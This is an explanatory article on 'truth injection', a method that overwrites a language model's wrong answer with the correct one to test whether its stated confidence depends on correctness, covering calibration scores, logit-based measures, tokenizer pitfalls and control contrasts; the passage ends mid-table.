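# Truth injection: testing whether a language model's stated confidence depends on its answer being correct

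## Why can calibration scores not show that confidence depends on correctness?

Truth injection is a test for large language models. The experimenter supplies the correct answer to a question, for instance by overwriting the model's answer, and measures how much the model's stated confidence changes. Stated confidence, also called verbalized or verbal confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely an answer is to be correct, such as "85%" or "highly likely". People who rely on a model's answers want this confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and researchers have graded it for years with a few standard scores. But those scores can be good even when the stated confidence has no connection with the particular answer it accompanies, so researchers also need an experiment.

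### How to get a confidence figure out of a model

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is the right figure for a pure guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses words instead. Its prompt shows the model the question, the options and the model's own earlier answer, and offers ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

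Researchers also choose when to ask for confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared a one-stage version, in which the model gives its answer and confidence in a single reply, with a two-stage version, which asks for confidence a turn later. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tried asking for the rating in a new chat session. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of a confidence statement determines what information it can draw on. A number given before the answer, for example, can reflect only the question.

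Stated confidence is easy to confuse with the probability of the answer's tokens. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every candidate next token. Multiplying the probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. A false sentence can still have likely wording. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits the ones before it. One answer can also take many forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which splits the probability between them. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues instead sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one came up.

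The other quantity is P(True), which comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model gives to "(A)". Like stated confidence, P(True) is about whether an answer is correct, but it comes from the model's internal probabilities rather than a figure the model writes down.

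### What the scores measure

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers that a model rates at 80%, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to how many answers it holds:

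ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The *Brier score* works answer by answer. With c for the confidence, and y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. A model that says 50% every time gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever happens.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

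A small example illustrates all three. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two of those are correct.

- **ECE.** The gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in the upper bin and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15.
- **Brier.** The upper five contribute 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85. The lower five contribute 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225.
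- **AUROC.** Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 12 of them, 10 are ties, and the wrong answer wins 2. That gives (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

Tian and colleagues used ECE to compare kinds of confidence in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions. The ECE was 0.140 for answer probability, 0.164 for P(True), and 0.068 for stated confidence in the one-stage version. Asking in two stages raised the ECE of stated confidence to 0.131.

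ECE has a well-known flaw: it can be zero even when a model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. This happens, for example, if the model is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for also reporting AUROC in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers, so it seems to fix the flaw.

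Suppose that, of the ten answers above, the five at 90% were all attempts at one easy question and the five at 60% were all attempts at one hard question. The arithmetic stays the same. But the model gave 90% to every attempt at the easy question, including the wrong one, and 60% to every attempt at the hard question, including the two that were right. Within each question, AUROC is therefore 0.5, which is chance level. The 0.71 comes entirely from the difference between the questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which nine of ten responses to one question are correct and one of ten to another. The pooled AUROC is then 0.9, but it is still 0.5 within each question.

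### An estimator that never reads the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the extreme case of this idea in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They generated 100,000 questions and gave each a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each question got ten answers, each correct with probability 1 − d. Their question-only estimator takes no input from the answers and outputs 1 − d as its confidence for all ten. For comparison, they ran an oracle that outputs the actual correctness, a constant guess of 0.5, and a random estimator that outputs 1 with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise.

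| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Question difficulty only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Random 0 or 1, weighted by difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 follow directly from the setup, though they would look very good in a paper about a real model. With p = 1 − d, a share p of the answers given confidence p is correct by construction, so the estimator is calibrated and its ECE reflects only sampling noise. Its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over the range from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about 0.17. The AUROC is high because correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones. Correct answers have density 2p along the confidence scale and wrong answers have density 2(1 − p), so a random correct answer has higher confidence than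 a random wrong one with probability 5/6, or about 0.83.

That 5/6 depends on the even spread of difficulty. If every question were equally hard, the estimator would score 0.5. If the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the estimator would score a perfect 1.0 without reading any answers. Real data can be fairly close to this second case. Wang and colleagues sampled fifty responses to each question in their training set, and 61% of the responses were to questions where all fifty were right or all fifty were wrong.

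Real models have also produced confidence figures that could not have depended on an answer but still tended to rank successes above failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis and, before attempting each one, gave its probability of resolving it. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the mean probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Calibration was very poor (ECE 0.513, Brier 0.351, worse than saying 50% throughout), yet AUROC was 0.714. That AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes and some shared a proof strategy.

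Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions. For this score, they counted a question as known if more than half of 30 sampled answers were right. They acknowledge in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows itself.

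In practice, confidence follows difficulty to some degree. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between an item's difficulty and mean stated confidence in small open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers only mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly, so correctness cannot explain its results. Difficulty was measured by how many other models failed the problem. Two indirect signs of uncertainty still rose with difficulty: disagreement between a model's answers to reworded versions of a problem (rank correlation 0.49) and the spread of meanings in its repeated answers (0.44).

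### How informative stated confidence is in current models

Results for recent frontier models vary a great deal with the task, and the best come from trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 trivia questions, dropping one whose answer was disputed. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, with ECEs of 0.048 and 0.029. A second request, labelled P(True), reached AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.920. The study had no access to token probabilities, so this "P(True)" is a number the model reported afterwards, which makes it another form of stated confidence. The two models made only eight and nine errors, so a couple of different mistakes would have shifted all of these figures. Rewording the request while keeping the answers fixed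 also moved the ratings by 0.043 to 0.084 on average.

AUROC is lower on harder questions. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested models on graduate-level science, medical licensing and mixed professional questions. Stated confidence gave AUCs (the same measure as AUROC) between 0.65 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 0.57 and 0.69 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers calculated these from a score fitted to five ratings per question, rather than from the raw ratings. They graded the answer picked by their own text-comparison method, which agreed with the model's majority answer on 94% of questions.

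The same study also compared stated confidence with a measure of question difficulty. The researchers had a separate "proposer" model suggest possible answers and checked how often the correct one was among them. This measure uses nothing that the tested model wrote. It requires the answer key, so it can't serve as a confidence score in ordinary use, but it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in four of the six pairings of these two models with the three benchmarks.

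Stated confidence is sometimes almost unrelated to correctness. On a task about guessing the age of a text's author, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports correlations between the two of +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Calibration also varies widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. On a chart-reading quiz, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports mean confidence of about 98 out of 100 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the items right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%.

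The probability a model assigns to an answer option can score well where it is available. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.895 and a Brier score of 0.071 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions on 1,271 questions. These scores do not show that the confidence a model states in writing is reliable, because that is a different quantity. Small open models do much worse on stated confidence. In the study of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, it was near the top of the scale for almost every answer, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

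All of these results are correlations. They measure whether high confidence tends to go with correct answers on a given set of questions, which may be enough for deciding which answers to double-check. But they don't show what the confidence depends on. Even the score of about 0.95 on trivia, with one answer per question, could result from question difficulty alone.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the *same* question helps because it keeps difficulty constant. Zhou and colleagues did this for token-level certainty, a measure of how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, in five open models on mathematics and science questions. In every model, all four versions of the measure distinguished between questions better than they distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. In GPT-OSS-20B, they distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question at close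 to chance level.

Even that comparison only observes what a model happens to write, and a model's right and wrong attempts at a question can differ in other ways, such as the length of the reasoning before the answer. In one of the small open models in the saturation study, longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for difficulty). To isolate the answer's effect, an experimenter has to keep the question and instructions the same, change the answer, and see whether the confidence changes. Xia and colleagues went on to compare the confidence that real models give to different answers to the same question. Truth injection deliberately changes the answer to the correct one.

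## How is truth injection carried out?

Zhao, He and colleagues at the University of Virginia introduced truth injection in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026). They wanted to find the parts of a language model that cause it to state high confidence in wrong answers. They needed pairs of almost identical prompts that led the model to different levels of confidence, and they made each pair by correcting one of the model's wrong answers.

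The experiments used two small open models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The questions came from three datasets: PopQA (14,267 short factual questions), MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and NQOpen (3,610 questions based on Google searches).

### The procedure

One of the PopQA questions is about the occupation of a man called Henry Feilden. The test goes through five steps:

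1. **Answer.** The model answers the question. Here it says "architect".
2. **First confidence reading.** A second prompt asks the model how confident it is in its answer, as a whole number from 0 to 99.
3. **Selection.** The researchers compare the answer with the gold answer, which is the one the dataset lists as correct. They keep only the questions that the model got wrong. The gold answer for Feilden is "politician", so this question stays in.
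4. **Replacement.** They overwrite the model's turn in the conversation with the gold answer and leave all the other text as it was. The conversation now looks as if the model had said "politician".
5. **Second confidence reading.** They run the model on the edited conversation and read its confidence again.

The result is the change between the two readings. Both readings are for the same question, so its difficulty stays constant.

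Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer and the confidence in two steps, so they can edit the completed answer before the model produces any confidence. This also lets them study the confidence step on its own. The replacement text becomes the *committed answer*, the answer in the model's own turn when the confidence question arrives. The model has no separate memory of its original answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a transformer's computation depends only on the tokens before it, so pasting in an answer has the same effect as having the model generate those tokens.

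Step 4 replaces the whole turn, so replacing a full-sentence reply with a single word would change its style as well as its content. Asking for short answers in step 1 avoids this.

Zhao and colleagues inserted the gold answer rather than random words because they wanted both prompts to be ordinary text. Meaningless tokens could change the model's internal activity simply because they are strange, and that would be hard to separate from a change in confidence. "Politician" avoids this problem because it is a normal answer to a question about someone's occupation. A plausible wrong answer such as "lawyer" would avoid it too, so this is a good reason to avoid gibberish but not a reason to prefer the true answer. The study therefore also needed a control with wrong answers.

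This procedure is the *replacement form* of truth injection, in which the correct answer becomes the answer the model rates. In the *hint form*, a user or document supplies the correct answer before or beside the answer being rated. For example, the model's turn could still say "architect" while the user adds that an encyclopedia lists Feilden as a politician. High confidence would then be confidence in "architect", not in "politician" as it would be after a replacement, so the same change in confidence has opposite meanings in the two forms. The model's response to a hint can also depend on how reliable the source is. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes one hint in which the user got the answer from a ouija board and another in which several other language models agreed on it, though it uses hints for a different purpose and doesn't measure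 confidence. Even without a hint, confidence can depend on whose message contains the rated answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by moving the same answer between the model's message and the user's.

### TSLD: reading confidence before the model writes it

Zhao and colleagues wanted a finer measure of the change than simply subtracting one stated number from the other, because a model can write "90" both times even though its preference for 90 has become much weaker. Their search for the responsible parts of the network also relied on gradients, which require a quantity that varies smoothly.

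They therefore used *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so the token with the highest logit is the most likely one. Their measure, the Target-Set Logit Difference (TSLD), compares the logits of two fixed sets of numbers at the end of the confidence prompt, just before the model writes its reply:

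H = {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}

L = {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

TSLD = (mean of ℓ(c₁) for c in H) − (mean of ℓ(c₁) for c in L)

Here c₁ is the first token of the number c, and ℓ(c₁) is that token's logit. A high TSLD means that the model leans towards high numbers. The effect of the replacement is then:

ΔTSLD = TSLD after replacement − TSLD before replacement

A negative ΔTSLD means that confidence fell when the correct answer went in. The logits in this example are invented, and each number has its own token:

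| Numbers | Logits with "architect" | Mean | Logits with "politician" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99 | 14.0, 14.5, 17.0, 16.5, 18.0, 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.0, 13.0, 15.0, 13.0, 14.0, 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 9.0, 9.5, 8.0, 10.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 9.0 | 12.0, 11.5, 9.0, 12.5, 10.0, 11.0 | 11.0 |

TSLD is 15.5 − 9.0 = 6.5 before the replacement and 13.0 − 11.0 = 2.0 after it, so ΔTSLD is −4.5. The number with the highest logit changes from 90 to 80. If no number outside the two sets has a higher logit, and this imaginary model always writes its most likely number, the correct answer would lower its stated confidence from 90 to 80.

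Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the low mean instead of using the high mean alone. The first is that only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If every logit in the first column rose by 3, the high mean would go from 15.5 to 18.5, but the probabilities would stay the same. TSLD would also stay at 6.5, because both means would rise by 3.

The second reason is that Zhao and colleagues went on to switch off or alter parts of the model, which can lower the high mean just by damaging the model's ability to write numbers. A real loss of confidence should lower the high logits and raise the low ones, as in the example. Damage that lowers all the number logits equally doesn't change TSLD. But damage that makes them all alike would bring TSLD to around zero, which would look like a large loss of confidence. Reporting the two means separately would reveal this.

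ΔTSLD should also agree with the change in the confidence number the model writes. On PopQA, the correlation between the two was 0.815 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.734 for Llama-3.2-3B. ΔTSLD therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the stated change for Qwen (r² = 0.66) and a little over half for Llama (r² = 0.54). That is good enough for comparing averages over many questions, but the two measures can easily disagree on a single question.

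### What the first token leaves out

TSLD uses only the first token of each number, and the two models split numbers differently. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, checked the tokenizers of several models. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit, so a two-digit number takes two tokens, while Llama-3 has single tokens for two-digit numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, give the full range for the Llama-3 tokenizer: every integer from 0 to 999 has its own token. So the same formula uses different tokens in the two models:

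| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens for the high set | 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99 |
| First tokens for the low set | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |

For Qwen, 70 and 75 share the token "7", so their logits are the same number counted twice. The formula reduces to this:

TSLD (Qwen) = [ℓ(7) + ℓ(8) + ℓ(9)] ÷ 3 − [ℓ(0) + 2ℓ(1) + 2ℓ(2) + ℓ(3)] ÷ 6

The twelve numbers have become seven digits. A move from 70 to 79 doesn't show up, but this is a small loss because the tens digit carries most of the information. One-digit replies are a bigger problem. A model about to state a confidence of 7 out of 99 would have a high logit for "7", which TSLD would count as high confidence. The 0–99 scale does avoid the worst misreading. On a scale that goes up to 100, complete certainty would begin with "1", which the formula counts as low confidence.

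Llama's tokenizer avoids these collisions but leaves 95 uncovered, because 95 isn't in the high set and no other number in the set covers it. In Qwen, the "9" of 90 and 99 also covers 95. This difference could matter because some models give 95 often. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the larger Qwen3-32B gave a confidence of exactly 95% for more than half of its answers on SST-2, a text classification test. If Llama did something similar, TSLD would miss the number it gives most often.

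For both models, TSLD leaves out the middle of the confidence scale. If confidence drops from 85 to 65, TSLD reflects the weaker preference for 85 but not the stronger preference for 65. Its absolute values also aren't comparable between models. Zhao and colleagues report baseline TSLDs on PopQA of 10.05 for Qwen and 4.79 for Llama, but this doesn't mean Qwen is twice as confident.

Another problem is that the model's next token may not be a number. Chat models often open with words such as "Sure" or "Certainly", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, and Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for a space before a number, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026). If the model is about to write a word or a space, the digit logits at that position are for a reply it is unlikely to give. To prevent a leading space, Kumaran and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that it would be "scored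 WRONG!" if it put one before the first digit.

A small pilot can catch most of these problems. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) relies on the first token of a diagnosis label, so it began by checking 50 images per model to make sure no two labels started with the same token. For confidence, the equivalent check is to list the first token of every number in the two sets and count how often the model's actual reply starts with one of them.

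When different confidence levels start with the same token, researchers can change the scale or read more of the number. Kumaran and colleagues changed the scale. In one experiment they reworded their confidence phrases so that each began with a different token, and in another they used a scale from 0 to 9, which needs only one digit. They also measured the logit of the model's original confidence phrase minus the average logit of the other phrases, which is similar to TSLD.

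An experimenter can read the whole number in a model like Qwen by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. The probability of a reply beginning "75" is the probability of "7" times the probability of "5" given "7". Multiplying by the probability that the number ends there distinguishes 7 from 70. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) scores numbered answer options this way because options 1 and 10 begin with the same token in digit-by-digit tokenizers. Using the whole scale is easier in Llama, where each number is one token. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, turns the logits of all the numbers from 0 to 100 into a probability distribution. Using this distribution would restore 95 and the middle of the scale to the measurement.

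### Other number sets and other wordings

The choice of twelve numbers is somewhat arbitrary, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether it affected their main result, a ranking of the model components that contribute most to the fall in confidence. They repeated the search with four other pairs of sets, using Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, and compared the top ten components each time. They measured overlap using the Jaccard similarity, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

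| High set | Low set | Overlap with the original top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 85, 90, 99 | 0, 10, 20 | 1.00 |
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 99 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 0.82 |
| 80, 90, 99 | 0, 15, 30 | 0.82 |
| 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 99 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35 | 0.82 |

For two lists of ten, 0.82 means that they share nine components (9 ÷ 11). This overlap is high, but Qwen's tokenizer makes the test easier than it seems. All five versions have the digits 8 and 9 in the high set and 1 in the low set, so they mostly weight the same logits differently. Two of them also have 5 in the low set, though in Qwen the token "5" begins every number in the fifties. Llama would have been a harder test, since each change of set there brings in different tokens. The overlap also measures only whether the search finds the same components, not whether ΔTSLD stays the same size.

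The size of ΔTSLD depends on how the confidence question is worded. Again with Qwen on PopQA, the mean ΔTSLD was −7.07 with the original prompt, −10.63 with "How certain are you that it is correct?", −3.75 with a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and −3.35 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" The three new wordings shared eight, seven and six of the original top ten components, in that order. The collision between "100" and the low numbers might have distorted the figure for the 0–100 scale, but the last wording gave a similar figure without mentioning 100. Because wording alone can change the value threefold, a ΔTSLD of −7 is hard to interpret without another value from the same model and prompt to compare it with.

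### Testing a model without access to its logits

Researchers can compute TSLD only if they can get at the logits. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that return no token probabilities. The test still works with the stated number alone:

Δc = stated confidence after replacement − stated confidence before replacement

In the invented example above, Δc would be 80 − 90 = −10.

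The replacement itself needs no special access. *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, says that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore send the question, an assistant message containing "politician", and a user message asking for the model's confidence. Newer Claude models reject conversations that end with a partly written assistant message (a "prefill"), but this one ends with a user message.

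Reasoning is a bigger complication because Claude Opus 5.5 has thinking turned on by default and may reason before giving its number. It could work through the Feilden question again and rate "politician" against its new conclusion, whereas Zhao and colleagues took an immediate reading. Reasoning from the first step can also affect the comparison. Claude's original reply can include a thinking block, so if the experimenter sends that reply back whole but writes the replacement by hand, the two conversations differ by more than the answer. The experimenter can avoid this by writing both assistant messages by hand, as plain text.

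Models also tend to state confidence using only a few distinct numbers. Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on SST-2, and across four classification datasets Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the five most common values made up between 45% and 93% of ratings, depending on the method. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering on round numbers for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on a 0–100 scale. Many replacements will therefore produce a Δc of exactly zero, even when the model's preferences have shifted, and others will produce a jump of five or ten points.

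Averaging several sampled ratings for each prompt helps. With four samples, the share of Qwen3-32B's ratings that fell on the five most common values dropped from 92% to 45%, though the cost was about four times as high. Some services return token probabilities but not full logits, and for these Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a cheaper method. They take the probability of each digit in the tens place and in the units place and compute the expected value:

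confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

In both sums, d runs from 0 to 9. The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't, but the error is small because the tens digit contributes most of the value. On SST-2, it turned the eight values into 630.

A confidence rating that starts at 95 out of 99 can rise by only four points but fall by 95, so a few large falls can outweigh many small rises in the average Δc. Counting how many ratings rose, fell and stayed the same, alongside the average, shows when this happens.

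## What would each possible change in confidence mean?

If confidence changes when the correct answer is inserted, correctness may not be the cause, because the two answers also differ in other ways. "Politician" may be a more common answer than "architect", it may suit the question better, and it isn't the answer the model chose. Zhao and colleagues write that their design "isolates the causal effect of answer correctness", but it isolates the effect of changing the answer, which includes these other differences.

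### Answer-dependence and truth-sensitivity

Xia and colleagues write confidence as a function of the answer y, the question x and the prompt t:

c = f(y, x, t)

Truth injection keeps x and t fixed and changes y. The results can provide evidence about two properties of f. *Answer-dependence* is how much c changes when y changes, whether or not either answer is true. *Truth-sensitivity* is how much higher c is for a correct answer than for a comparable wrong one. Truth-sensitive confidence has to be answer-dependent, but the reverse isn't true. If a model gave higher confidence to longer answers, its confidence would be answer-dependent but might have no truth-sensitivity.

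Confidence can also lack both properties, even when the model gives it after answering. *CALIBER* distinguishes two probabilities that a confidence figure might estimate. With z for the model's reasoning and ŷ for its answer, they are:

question-conditioned: P(correct | x)

answer-conditioned: P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

A model that has already answered could estimate the second probability, but it could also still give the first.

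Xia and colleagues measure answer-dependence with a score they call sensitivity. They sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning, and check whether confidence differs more between groups than within a group. In the simulation described earlier, the oracle scored 1.00 and the question-only estimator scored 0. The score needs no correctness labels, which helps when grading is expensive or the question is ambiguous, but without them it can't measure truth-sensitivity. Because it uses the absolute size of each difference, a reversed oracle, which gives correct answers 0 and wrong ones 1, would also score 1.00.

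The random estimator scored 0.18 in that simulation without using the answers, because the score includes random differences. So a change in confidence is weak evidence even that confidence depends on the answer, until the experimenter knows how much confidence varies when the answer stays the same.

### If confidence rises

If the model is more confident in "politician" than it was in "architect", it may have recognised the correct answer. A model can fail to produce an answer but still give it a high confidence rating when shown it, much as people can recognise names they couldn't recall.

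Familiarity would have the same effect. "Politician" is a very common answer to questions about occupation, so a model could rate it highly without having any information about Feilden. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) concluded that models' internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. Although this conclusion is about internal states rather than the numbers a model writes, it makes familiarity a serious rival explanation.

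Confidence may also rise just because the new answer fits the question better. Kumaran and colleagues argue that stated confidence comes from an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, separate from the computation that produced the answer. If the original answer had been a country, almost any occupation would fit better, so both "lawyer" and "politician" would raise confidence. A very low first reading would also leave more room for confidence to rise than to fall.

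### If confidence stays the same

If the model's confidence doesn't change, the obvious explanation is that it depends on the question and not on the answer. A more extreme possibility is that it depends on neither, and the model gives nearly everything the same high rating. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found something close to this in the model it examined. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it used words and 80% when it gave a number. It tended to choose 5, the number for "certain", in every situation.

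An unchanged confidence rating doesn't prove that the injected answer had no effect. The model may find both answers equally plausible, in which case equal ratings are reasonable. The effect may be too small to change the rating if the model uses only a few round numbers. Two effects can also cancel, for example if the injected answer being correct adds ten points and the switch away from the model's preferred answer removes ten. The average change over many questions can hide even more, because it will be near zero if half the ratings rise by 20 points and half fall by 20.

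### If confidence falls

A real fall in confidence means the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. This shows that its stated confidence depends on the answer, but the change is the opposite of what we would expect if confidence tracked correctness.

This isn't necessarily a fault in how the model produces its confidence. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 90% chance of being the capital of Australia. A country has one capital in the usual sense, so the chances of Sydney and Canberra can't add up to more than 100%, and a consistent model would give Canberra 10% at most. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" should then lower its confidence by at least 80 points. The model is wrong about Australia, but its ratings are consistent with each other. A *small* fall is actually harder to defend here, since 90% for Sydney and 72% for Canberra make 162%. (Feilden is a less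 tidy case because a man can be both an architect and a politician.)

Truth injection uses only questions that the model got wrong. If the model normally gives its highest-ranked answer, every replacement, true or false, is one it ranked lower. Confidence that follows the model's ranking will therefore tend to fall throughout the test.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests another explanation for a fall in confidence. In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. The pattern also held in four reasoning models on four benchmarks. If stated confidence mainly expresses readiness to commit, a fall means that the model is less ready to commit to "politician" than to "architect", and is only weak evidence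 about which is true.

### The correctness contrast

All three outcomes are ambiguous because the experimenter has seen the effect of only one replacement. To resolve this, the experimenter also replaces the original answer with a plausible wrong answer and compares the two changes in confidence. The *correctness contrast* is the change caused by the gold answer minus the change caused by a matched wrong answer to the same question.

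Suppose the model gives 90 to its original wrong answer, 72 to the gold answer and 70 to the matched wrong answer:

- Change with the gold answer: 72 − 90 = −18
- Change with the matched wrong answer: 70 − 90 = −20
- Correctness contrast: −18 − (−20) = +2

Nearly all of the 18-point fall in confidence comes from switching to a different answer, since another wrong answer lowered confidence by slightly more. The truth of "politician" may have raised confidence by two points, so the −18 alone is not evidence that the truth made the model much less confident.

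The original rating cancels out of the calculation:

[f(gold) − f(original)] − [f(wrong) − f(original)] = f(gold) − f(wrong)

So the contrast is simply the confidence in the gold answer minus the confidence in the matched wrong one, which is the difference in the definition of truth-sensitivity. The original answer still matters in the raw change, and the two measures can disagree completely, as these invented cases show:

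| Original | Gold | Matched wrong | Raw change | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 70 | −18 | +2 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 | +50 |
| 60 | 75 | 75 | +15 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 80 | −30 | −20 |

In one of the two cases with no raw change, the model gives every answer 90. In the other, it rates the truth as highly as its own mistake but rates another wrong answer far lower. The 15-point rise is not evidence that the model recognizes the truth, because the matched wrong answer produces the same rise.

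A contrast of +2 on one question means very little, since rewording the confidence request changed ratings by more than that on average in tests by Meyer and colleagues. Experimenters therefore need the average contrast over many questions and an estimate of its uncertainty. In multiple-choice tests they can easily get several wrong answers per question, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have already measured confidence in every option, not just the one the model ranked highest.

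The contrast also depends on how well the two answers are matched. If "politician" is a more familiar answer than "lawyer", some of the difference comes from familiarity. And if the model gives both a confidence of 99, the contrast is zero even if it would have rated the truth higher on a scale that went higher. Zhao and colleagues ran a control with plausible wrong answers, and these moved confidence about as much as the truth did.

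### The three groups in the circuit study

Zhao and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers responded to truth injection in different ways. They sorted them into three groups by ΔTSLD, the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, using a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau):

| Group | Change after truth injection | Zhao and colleagues' description | Use |
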